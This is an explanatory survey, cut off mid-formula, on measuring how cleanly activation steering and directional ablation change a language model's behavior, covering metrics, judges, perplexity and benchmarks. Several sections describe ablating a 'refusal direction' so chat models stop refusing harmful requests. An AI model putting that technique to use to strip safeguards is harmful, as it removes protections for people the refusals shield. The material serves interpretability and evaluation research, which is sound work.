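# Judging how cleanly activation steering or ablation controls a behavior

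## What steering and ablation change, and what a clean effect means

Activation steering and directional ablation change a language model's behavior while it runs, without retraining it. A model computes many intermediate numbers between reading a prompt and producing the next word. Steering adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to them, and ablation deletes one component from them. Both methods take little compute, and a few hundred example prompts are often enough to set them up. Judging the outcome is harder because the model uses the same intermediate numbers for everything it does, so an edit aimed at one behavior can disturb others.

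Published interventions differ in their side effects. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, deleted one direction from the activations of 13 open-source chat models, which then almost stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little of their other abilities. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, raised the instruction-following model Alpaca's score on a truthfulness test from 32.5% to 65.1%, but found that truthfulness traded off against helpfulness.

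### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. The vectors the model computes along the way are its activations.

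*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in terms of a residual stream. Each token has its own stream, a vector that at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's stream to another's, and the MLP works on each token separately. The vector may hold hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

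Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it, so an edit at layer 15 can still affect the computation at layer 30. The individual numbers in the stream carry no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, rotate the model's weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same behavior. Researchers therefore look for a direction, a particular mixture of all the numbers, along which activations lie further out when a quality such as politeness is present. The idea that models store concepts this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and a single direction may not capture every behavior. Li and colleagues found a second truth-related direction, at right angles to their first, that also separated true from false answers better than chance.

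### Finding a direction by subtracting means

The usual recipe is difference-in-means. Researchers collect two sets of prompts, one that has the quality they care about and one that lacks it. They run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at the same layer and the same token position each time. Then they average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the quality) − (mean activation without it)

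For refusal, Arditi and colleagues recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the chat template tokens between the instruction and the model's answer. They computed a difference vector for every layer at each of those positions, then tested each vector on another 32 prompts of each kind. They looked for one whose ablation stopped refusals and whose addition caused them, and which otherwise changed the model's behavior as little as possible. This selection presumably explains part of the cleanness of their final result, and a direction chosen only for its target effect lacks that advantage.

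According to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between two prompts, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages that difference over many pairs of prompts.

A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart would also supply a direction, but EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argued in a blog post for using the difference in means, v. The researchers' labels only approximate whatever concept the model works with. Suppose the model's own version of the concept is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, with unknown weights β, and this sum predicts the labels at least a little better than a constant guess would. Then β·v must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the sum would on average be no higher on prompts with the quality than on prompts without it, and a constant would predict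 just as well. Adding v therefore moves the model's version of the concept the right way, whatever the exact weights are. For any other direction, some weights that fit these assumptions would make the concept move the wrong way.

The guarantee covers only the sign of the change in one linear quantity, not the size of that change or what else in the model depends on v.

### Addition and ablation

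Activation addition shifts an activation x by the vector v times a strength a:

x' = x + a·v

Directional ablation removes from x whatever part of it lies along the direction. Here r is v scaled to length one, and r·x is the dot product, a number that measures how far x extends along r:

x' = x − r(r·x)

In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the mean activation is (5, 6) on harmful prompts and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r is (0.6, 0.8). Adding v at strength 0.5 to the harmless mean x gives (2, 2) + 0.5·(3, 4) = (3.5, 4), halfway to the harmful mean. For ablation, r·x = 0.6·2 + 0.8·2 = 2.8, and subtracting 2.8·(0.6, 0.8) from x leaves (0.32, −0.24), which has no component along r. The table shows the same arithmetic for the harmful mean and for an input at right angles to r.

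| Input x | r·x | After addition, a = 0.5 | Distance moved | After ablation | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6), harmful mean | 7.8 | (6.5, 8) | 2.5 | (0.32, −0.24) | 7.8 |
| (2, 2), harmless mean | 2.8 | (3.5, 4) | 2.5 | (0.32, −0.24) | 2.8 |
| (4, −3), at right angles to r | 0 | (5.5, −1) | 2.5 | (4, −3) | 0 |

Addition shifts the activations of every input by the same amount, whether the prompt asks for a cake recipe or a bomb recipe. Ablation removes only the component an activation already has along the direction r, so it leaves activations with no such component unchanged. This is a good reason to expect less collateral damage from ablation, though this may not always hold.

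Ablation treats zero along r as the absence of the quality. In the toy example the harmless mean is 2.8 along r, so ablation moves an ordinary harmless prompt to a point where harmless prompts do not normally lie. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) reports that Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network, output nonsense after ablation. The paper's fix restores the amount that harmless prompts normally have, x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m), where m is the harmless mean. This sends both means to (2, 2) in the toy example, and it restored coherent text in the RWKV model. The paper also describes a weakness of steering by adding a vector. Adding the same vector to every input leaves the gap between inputs unchanged, and in Llama 3 8B Instruct the same strength could leave the model answering a harmless request and refusing a harmful one.

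Researchers also apply the operations in different places. Arditi and colleagues added v at a single layer but ablated r at every layer, in both cases at every token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes the direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can write the component back in if it is ablated at only one. Li and colleagues, working on truthfulness, added vectors only to the outputs of selected attention heads. They measured strength in standard deviations of the activations along each direction, whereas in the formula above strength is a multiple of v. A strength of 1 can therefore mean different amounts of steering in different studies.

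*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes how steering and ablation together test a direction's role in a behavior. Producing the behavior by adding the direction is evidence that the direction is sufficient for it, and abolishing the behavior by removing the direction is evidence that it is necessary. Neither result shows what else the intervention changed.

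### Why one success rate cannot settle the matter

Suppose a chat model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests, and each of three different edits lowers that number to 2. All the figures here are invented.

| | Untouched model | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, of 100 harmful requests | 96 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensible answers, of 100 harmless requests | 98 | 97 | 3 | 96 |
| Score on a four-option knowledge test | 70% | 69% | 26% | 69% |
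| Agreement with users' false claims | 12% | 13% | 0% | 58% |

The edits tie on success rate. Edit B broke the model, which now outputs strings of unrelated words that hardly ever contain a refusal. They never contain agreement with a false claim either, so B also appears to eliminate flattery. Any test that counts unwanted outputs will favor a model that no longer produces meaningful text. The knowledge test reveals B's damage, since guessing among four options would score 25%. Edit C is harder to catch because the model still writes fluently and keeps its knowledge. Only a test of a behavior the edit wasn't meant to change reveals the damage.

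Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They noted that phrase matching does not check whether the response makes sense, so they added a score from Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or harmful. Nonsense would count as a non-refusal on the phrase test and presumably as safe on the harm test. That unusual combination would identify Edit B, but it would not distinguish Edit A from Edit C.

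Truthfulness scores can mislead in a different way, because a model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never states a falsehood. Li and colleagues therefore multiply truthfulness by informativeness in their main score. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a case in which steering against social stereotypes affected the wrong outputs. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate scores hid this.

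### Four requirements for a clean effect

The field has no settled definition of a clean intervention. The nearest thing comes from Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, who separate efficacy (does the target property change?) from specificity (does only the target property change?). They split specificity into general abilities and fluency, behaviors closely related to the target, and those same related behaviors under changed conditions such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Adding the question of strength to their scheme gives four requirements, all of them measurable:

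1. The target effect is large, relative to how far the behavior could have moved.
2. The model loses little coherence and capability. Its output stays fluent and relevant, and it scores about as well as before on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.
3. There are few off-target effects, including on behaviors close to the target.
4. There is a usable range of strengths in which the three conditions above hold at the same time.

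An edit can satisfy one of these and fail another. The steering vectors in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) matched or beat prompting at producing personality traits, but coherence averaged 49.3 across all trials, compared with about 88 for prompting. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), turning up an internal feature of Claude 3 Sonnet related to gender bias raised the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, at strengths that left knowledge-test results largely intact. Such side effects seem common. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviors in three models and found that steering one behavior often shifted many others.

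The requirement that an effect hold over a range of strengths is the most open to dispute. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, test each method at a single strength, chosen once on separate calibration data, reasoning that nobody is likely to retune a deployed system for every new kind of prompt. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compare whole curves, because effect and side effects generally rise together with strength and a single point doesn't show how much one grows with the other. The two positions are close, since a single strength is a safe choice only if nearby strengths also work. When strengths nearly tie, Ding and colleagues prefer one on a stable stretch of the curve to one at an isolated peak. Anthropic tried strengths from −20 to 20 and found such a stretch between −5 and 5, where knowledge-test accuracy held up. Outside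 that range accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable.

What counts as "large" or "little" is still a judgment. Ding and colleagues set their pass thresholds on development data before running the reported tests, so at least the thresholds can't be changed afterwards.

The fourth requirement also applies to ablation. The ablation formula has no strength parameter, but a researcher can remove a fraction c of the component, x' = x − c·r(r·x), and vary c from 0 to 1, where c = 1 is full ablation.

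## Measuring the change in the target behavior

The first of the four requirements is a large target effect. Whether an effect counts as large depends on the scale used to report it and the method used to score the model's outputs.

### Percentage points, headroom and log-odds

The simplest measure is the score after the intervention minus the score before it, in percentage points. The headroom fraction divides that difference by the largest change possible from the baseline:

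headroom fraction = (after − before) / (best possible − before)

The third measure uses odds. A behavior with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds, and the effect is how far it moves:

log-odds effect = ln(p_after / (1 − p_after)) − ln(p_before / (1 − p_before))

Suppose one edit cuts refusals from 90% to 10%, and another raises truthful answers from 30% to 50%. Refusals fall by 80 points out of a possible 90, a headroom fraction of 0.89, and their log-odds fall from 2.197 to −2.197, a change of 4.39. Truthful answers rise by 20 points out of a possible 70, a headroom fraction of 0.29, and their log-odds rise from −0.85 to 0. The refusal edit has the larger effect on every scale, but by a factor of about 3 in headroom fraction, 4 in points and 5 in log-odds. For other pairs of edits, the ranking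 can also depend on the scale.

| Invented edit | Percentage points | Headroom fraction | Log-odds effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals lowered, 90% to 10% | 80 | 0.89 | 4.39 |
| Truthful answers raised, 30% to 50% | 20 | 0.29 | 0.85 |
| Polite answers raised, 90% to 98% | 8 | 0.80 | 1.69 |
| Answers in verse raised, 2% to 20% | 18 | 0.18 | 2.51 |

Apart from refusal, the truthfulness edit has the largest gain in points, the politeness edit has the largest headroom fraction, and the verse edit has the largest log-odds effect. Points measure how many responses changed, which is what a user would notice. The headroom fraction is the share of the possible change that the edit achieved. Log-odds come closest to measuring how strongly the edit acts on the behavior.

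Some theory supports measuring the change in log-odds. A derivation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) assumes that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation v, w·v + b. Adding m times the concept's direction d to v then changes the log-odds by m(w·d), so each extra unit of strength adds the same amount. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) has a related result for single tokens in a simplified model, where steering reweights each token's probability by a factor exponential in the strength. If each unit of strength adds 1 to the log-odds, a behavior that starts at 2% goes to 5%, 13%, 29%, 53% and 75%. The first unit adds 3 percentage points and the fourth adds 24, although both change the log-odds equally. Real models may not satisfy these assumptions, particularly at high strengths.

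The headroom fraction requires the researcher to choose a best possible score, and it exaggerates small changes near that score. With a best possible score of 100%, going from 98% to 99% closes half the remaining gap. Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add half a response to each count, but with 100 prompts, the difference between 0 and 1 remaining refusals is still 1.1 units of log-odds, which is more than the entire effect of the truthfulness edit in the table. If a paper reports the scores before and after the edit, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

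### Stock phrases and trained classifiers

All three scales start from a score for how often the behavior appears. The simplest way to get one is to search the responses for telltale words. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that steered a model toward weddings and counted words such as "bride" and "honeymoon". This can work for a topic, but there is no obvious set of words to count for an abstract trait such as corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change its goals.

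Refusals have stock phrases, but models can refuse without them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance, and divides non-compliance into explicit and implicit. A response that changes the subject would be implicit non-compliance, and a phrase search would probably miss it. The search would also wrongly count as a refusal a response that apologizes and then answers. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared two scorers on 28,400 responses to harmless requests. A search for explicit refusal phrases found refusals in 34.4% of them, while a language model acting as judge found refusals in 46.3%. Some of that gap could come from the judge mislabeling responses as refusals.

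A trained classifier learns from labeled examples to answer one fixed question, such as whether a response is harmful. On 45,200 responses to harmful requests, the judge in *Genesis Steering* agreed with the HarmBench classifier, a standard harm detector, 94.9% of the time. This rate makes both scorers look better than they are because most responses were easy negatives. The judge flagged 10.0% as compliance and the classifier flagged 11.5% as harmful, and two scorers flagging at random at those rates would agree on about 81%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.74. Among responses that at least one of them flagged, they agreed on only about three in five. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since a response can comply with a harmful request without containing anything harmful.

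Scoring errors distort the measured effect least when the error rates are the same before and after the intervention. Suppose a scorer catches 90% of real refusals and wrongly flags 10% of other responses. A true fall in refusals from 90% to 10% then appears as a fall from 82% to 18%, which shrinks the effect from 80 points to 64. Errors that change with steering are worse. If an edit leaves the model refusing just as often but in unfamiliar words, a search for common refusal phrases will show a large drop in refusals that didn't happen.

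### Language models as judges

Most recent steering papers that score open text use a language model as a judge, giving it the response and a rubric. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 score each response from 0 to 100 for the target trait, coherence and relevance, with a separate call for each. They treated an item as missing when the judge refused to score it. Dropping those items will bias the average if the judge refuses most often on the most extreme responses, which steering toward manipulation or deception might well produce.

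A judge can separate broken responses from successful ones if the rubric has a label for each. The judge in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) chose among three labels: normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. It matched a human annotator on 94% of the sampled responses. Other studies combine behavior and fluency into a single score, which is harder to interpret when one rises and the other falls.

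A judge's reliability depends a good deal on what it is judging. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), judges agreed well with people on whether a response was a refusal, but poorly on whether it was psychologically well grounded. The two human annotators also agreed only weakly on that second criterion (kappa 0.20, against 0.85 for refusal), and a judge can't be accurate about a quality that people can't agree on. The judge also gave higher scores on average than either annotator. *MetaSteer* (2026) reports moderately strong agreement, about 0.70, between GPT-4o-mini and one human annotator on 50 steered outputs. It also warns that steering studies often use the same model to write the material and to grade it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists other known faults, including sensitivity to prompt wording and answer position.

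### Answer letters and written answers

Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge. The prompt offers two options, one of which matches the behavior, and the researcher reads the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, rescales the two probabilities to sum to 1 and averages the result over questions. Others subtract the second option's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) from the first's, which gives the log-odds of choosing the first option over the second.

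Rescaling the probabilities of the answer options to sum to 100% can show a preference the model doesn't have. Suppose a model gives 2% to "A", 1% to "B" and 90% to "I", because it is about to write "I can't answer that". The rescaled score for A is 67%, though the model will choose neither option. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores are a very poor guide to what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics where refusal is likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) finds the same mismatch in Llama 2 7B Chat, and also finds that models generally score better on a knowledge test when researchers take the answer from the written text.

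Generated text can also hide the effect of steering. Pres and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and asked whether it would rather have a car now or a better one in a year. The prompt ended with the opening of a farsighted reply. The steered model completed it by choosing to wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But its next-word probabilities were 0.39 for "latter" (the later car), 0.39 for "immediate", and another 0.16 for "shorter" and "short". The model was slightly more likely to start by choosing the immediate reward, and a different random seed could have reversed the conclusion.

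Pres and colleagues therefore measure the likelihood the model assigns to whole written continuations, and they report the change separately for continuations that match the behavior and those that oppose it. The myopia vector lowered the likelihood of opposing continuations by 0.05 on their normalized scale, but it also lowered the likelihood of matching ones by 0.02. The gap between them widened, so reporting only the difference would hide that the model became no more likely to produce myopic text.

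Gains on multiple-choice questions can be highly repeatable and still not carry over to free writing. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes the multiple-choice format as a convenient testbed that doesn't represent real use, where steering has to hold over a whole response. In one example from Pres and colleagues, a corrigibility vector led the model to pick "Yes, I authorize this change" from two options. Asked the same question without options, the steered model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. In Raj's tests, gains on new multiple-choice questions closely tracked gains on the questions used for tuning (a rank correlation of 0.945), but they transferred unevenly to open text.

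### Does steering follow the meaning or the letter?

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested whether a multiple-choice gain comes from the meaning of an answer or from its letter. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behavior in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They built steering vectors by Contrastive Activation Addition from questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and changed only the answer key. If the new key is A = normal, B = expected, C = taboo, a vector that carries the meaning "expected" should now favor B, while one that carries the letter should still favor C, which now means taboo.

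Averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, steering mostly favored the original letters over the intended meanings. The researchers measured how far steering moved the log-likelihood of the target option relative to the option it steered away from, and subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length. The gain was 4.63 under the original key. Under the five other keys, it stayed between 3.00 and 4.13 for the original letters but ranged from −0.97 to 2.18 for the intended meanings. The −0.97 came from the key in the example above, so under that key steering pushed the model away from the intended meaning.

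C had also always been in the third row, so the vector might have carried the position instead. To check, Gao and colleagues tested all 108 combinations of the six possible keys, six row orders and three sets of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3). Labels mattered more than rows in every model. The effect also carried over from C to Z and 3, though more weakly. In this larger test, Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the label rather than the meaning, while Qwen followed the meaning.

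Gao and colleagues isolated the component of the vector that most directly changes the model's preference among option labels. It made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. Removing the label component did not reveal any stronger control over meaning.

One objection is that building the vector from one fixed key makes the problem more likely, and the results partly support this. When the researchers averaged vectors built under all six keys and rescaled the result to the same length, letter-following dropped in all four models. The gain under the original key also fell, from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that nearly three quarters of it had depended on the fixed lettering. The problem also varies with the data. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgments about actions, the average effect followed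 meaning under all five new keys.

Gao and colleagues then tested published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in both formats on two Llama 2 chat models. Three judge models scored 918 written responses from 0 to 10 for the behavior, and the researchers used the median score.

| Vector | Model | Change in multiple choice (log-likelihood gap) | Change in open text (0–10 scale) |
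|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

The columns use different units and strengths, so they can be compared only on whether each vector worked. In multiple choice, the refusal vector looked about as strong as the hallucination vector, but it didn't reliably increase refusals in open text. The sycophancy vector looked ineffective in multiple choice, but it made the smaller model's writing clearly more sycophantic. In open text, only that sycophancy change and the larger model's hallucination change were statistically distinguishable from zero.

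Poor judging probably doesn't explain the disagreement. On 180 responses that people scored without knowing the model or the strength, the judge panel's score was within one point of the human score 81.7% of the time, about as often as the two annotators were within one point of each other (82.2%). For refusal, a more plausible problem is that the prompts left little room for the score to change. One judge, GPT-5.1, recorded no change in refusal, which could happen if the model always answered the prompts, or always refused them, at every strength tested.

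### What an average hides

The average change in log-odds doesn't show whether steering moves some inputs in the wrong direction. If steering raises the log-odds of a behavior by 1 on average, it may have raised them by 1 on every input, or it may have raised them by 2 on two thirds of inputs and lowered them by 1 on the other third.

Steering often moves the model the wrong way on individual inputs. Early steering papers mostly reported aggregate results until Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined inputs one at a time in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They tested Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each input, they measured the logit difference between the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability,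 which is negative when steering moves the model the wrong way. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in many of the datasets where steering was unreliable, almost half the inputs had negative slopes.

Answer letters were part of the cause here too, although Tan and colleagues had randomized which letter marked the target answer. The model was easier to steer when the target answer was B in a corrigibility dataset, and when it was A in a self-awareness dataset. Shuffling the letters balances the training data but doesn't make the model equally steerable toward each letter. The researchers also added instructions to the system or user prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked on the original prompts tended to keep working, though less well on average, especially in Qwen.

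Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. The overall share stayed between 29% and 43% across seven types of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer.

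Two properties of the training activations did predict which directions would be reliable. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation differences it averages. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, if two pairs of prompts give the differences (5, 0) and (−3, 4), their mean is (1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 to each. If both differences were (3, 4), the similarity would be 1. Datasets with high agreement had larger steering effects and fewer inputs on which steering moved the behavior the wrong way.

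The other property is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index, the distance between the group means divided by the typical spread within a group:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the examples with and without the behavior, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. When the groups overlap, the steering vector describes the averages but not many of the individual examples. Both checks need only the training activations, so a researcher can run them before steering. Braun (2026) also found in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that the vector stabilized with about 150 pairs of examples for most datasets, and that vectors for more steerable behaviors needed fewer pairs.

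It is unclear whether these predictors work outside multiple choice. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors and found almost no correlation (r = −0.045) between the separation of the two groups and a judge's trait scores for the written responses. They measured separation as the size of the gap between the groups, without correcting for spread, so their measure differs from d′. The outcomes also differed, since Braun and colleagues scored only answer tokens, from a single model.

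## Measuring damage to fluency and general ability

The second requirement for a clean effect is that the model stays coherent and capable. Researchers look for damage in the model's next-token probabilities, the text it writes and its benchmark scores. An edit can look harmless on one of these measures and do badly on another.

### Cross-entropy loss and KL divergence

Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. The researcher runs the model on the text and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p, so a model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0. If the unsteered model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.77. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.25 and 0.5, the loss rises to 1.00. Many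 papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example, it rises from 2.15 to 2.71.

During this test, the model always continues from sensible text written by someone else, so the test can miss failures that appear when the model continues from its own words. An edit that makes the model repeat itself after fifty words of free writing may barely raise the loss.

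KL divergence compares all the next-token probabilities of two models at once. With P for the untouched model and Q for the edited one, it is a sum over every token in the vocabulary:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The result is 0 when the two models agree exactly. In the invented example below, only three words can follow "The film was".

| Next word | Untouched P | Steered Q | ln(P/Q) | P · ln(P/Q) |
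|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.2355 |
| fine | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | −0.0811 |
| odd | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.0693 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.085. Swapping P and Q gives 0.092, so a reported KL divergence has to include its direction.

KL divergence grows with any change in the model's output, including harmless changes and the one the researcher wanted. A shift from "big" to "large" raises it as much as an equal shift from "big" to "banana". Ablating refusal should produce a large KL divergence at the start of the reply to a harmful request, because the original model would have refused. KL divergence therefore measures damage only on prompts where the target behavior shouldn't arise, such as harmless requests in the case of refusal.

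### How the choice of text changes the result

The ln(P/Q) column in the table is also the change in cross-entropy loss when that word comes next. On text written by the untouched model, where "good" comes up 70% of the time, the edit raises the loss by 0.085 on average, which is the KL divergence. On text where the three words are equally common, the same edit lowers the average loss by 0.25. The loss falls because the edit moved the probabilities closer to the word frequencies in that text, not because it improved the model.

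Measuring loss on web text and on chat replies can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. Most web pages lack the chat template and question-and-answer form of ordinary chat use, so a steering vector built from chat prompts may do more or less harm on them than in chat. Chat replies are closer to ordinary use, but if another model or a person wrote them, the loss also reflects how much their style differs from the steered model's.

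Another procedure is to let the steered model write freely and then have an unsteered model compute the perplexity of the text. The scorer must be unsteered because a model stuck in a loop gives the next repetition a high probability. For this reason, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model, OLMo 2 13B, as the scorer.

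Published perplexities vary widely between papers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 2.27 for unsteered replies and 2.48 for steered ones. *VISPA* (2026), which also steers models toward particular human values, reports 13.98 and 16.05. *Selective Steering* (2026) treats a perplexity above 2.0 as a sign of unstable or collapsed text, a threshold that even the unsteered replies in the other two papers exceed.

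The definitions may differ as well. The spillover paper describes its perplexity as the negative log-likelihood of the reply, which is normally the loss that is exponentiated to get perplexity. Its increase from 2.27 to 2.48 is a rise in perplexity of about 23% if those figures are losses, or 9% if they are already perplexities. The rise in *VISPA* is 15%, which falls between the two, so a reader can't tell which paper's steering did more harm. Within one paper, the change from the unmodified model is still informative when the prompts and scorer are the same.

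Perplexity can also fall when the text gets worse. Macocco and colleagues point out that it is low for predictable text, such as repetition, and can be high for fluent writing in a complex style. This is a serious defect when measuring steering damage, because they also found that repetition explained at least part of the fluency lost to steering. The type-token ratio, a simpler statistic, matched their judge's fluency scores more closely. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the cat sat on the mat" scores 5/6 and "ideas ideas ideas ideas" scores 1/4. Longer texts reuse more words, so the ratio is only comparable between texts of similar length. *Selective Steering* adds checks for repeated four-token sequences and for stray characters from other scripts, along with a compression ratio, since repetitive text compresses well.

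### Judges of fluency and relevance

A steered model asked for a pasta recipe may write fluent English about trains, so fluency and relevance need separate scores. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning, uses a language model to score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are whether it expresses the target concept, whether it addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent.

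Researchers usually stop generation after a fixed number of tokens, so many replies end mid-sentence. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) tells the judge in its fluency rubric not to penalize a reply for where it stops. Without this instruction, a judge might give lower fluency scores to a steered model that just writes longer answers.

Macocco and colleagues checked a judge of this kind by rating 1,200 continuations themselves, without knowing which model or method had produced each one. They measured the judge's agreement with the human ratings using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.78 for the target concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction, while the human raters averaged 0.82 with one another on a shared set of 30. Many of the disagreements about instructions arose when a model was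 asked to "explain a belief" and defined the word "belief" instead, which the judge gave full marks and the people gave 1. The judge was lenient about replies that only restate the prompt, and a damaged model may well produce such replies.

Human ratings are also imperfect. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), comprehensibility ratings varied considerably between people, especially at higher steering strengths, where researchers most need a reliable measure of damage.

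Fluency and relevance scores don't measure factual accuracy, so a confident, well-written, on-topic reply with the wrong answer gets full marks on both.

### MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval

Tests with checkable answers can show whether steering or ablation has damaged a model's general ability. MMLU asks four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. GSM8K contains school math word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Yang and colleagues use MMLU, IFEval and a harder math test than GSM8K, and report how much scores change from the unmodified model.

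MMLU mainly tests whether a model can recognize a fact. If the researcher reads only the probabilities of the four answer letters, the model never has to write a sentence, so one that would start repeating itself by the third line can still score well. Macocco and colleagues object that recognizing facts has little to do with the usual goals of steering, such as producing a style or a persona. Braun notes that Contrastive Activation Addition lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points at strengths of +1 and −1, whereas large strengths made open-ended text visibly worse.

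GSM8K is better at detecting damage to a model's writing, because an error in an early step usually makes later steps wrong. But it covers only one kind of reasoning, and a model can still get the right number after its tone, honesty or knowledge of history has changed. IFEval checks the form of a reply and hardly any of its content, so four hundred words of nonsense satisfy a request for at least four hundred words. It can also penalize successful steering, since a model steered to be concise should fail that instruction.

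Test size matters as much as the choice of test. Suppose a steered model and the original model answer the same 200 questions. Steering turns 15 right answers into wrong ones and 7 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 8 questions, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 8.6. Because the interval includes zero, a paper might report "no significant loss of capability", even though the data fit a loss of 8 points about as well as they fit no loss.

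With the same error rates on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the interval would shrink to about half a point on either side. To claim that little was lost, a researcher should name the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies below it.

### Folding fluency into one score

Researchers who compare dozens of methods usually want one number for each. AxBench combines its three ratings with a harmonic mean, for which *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes out the formula:

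score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

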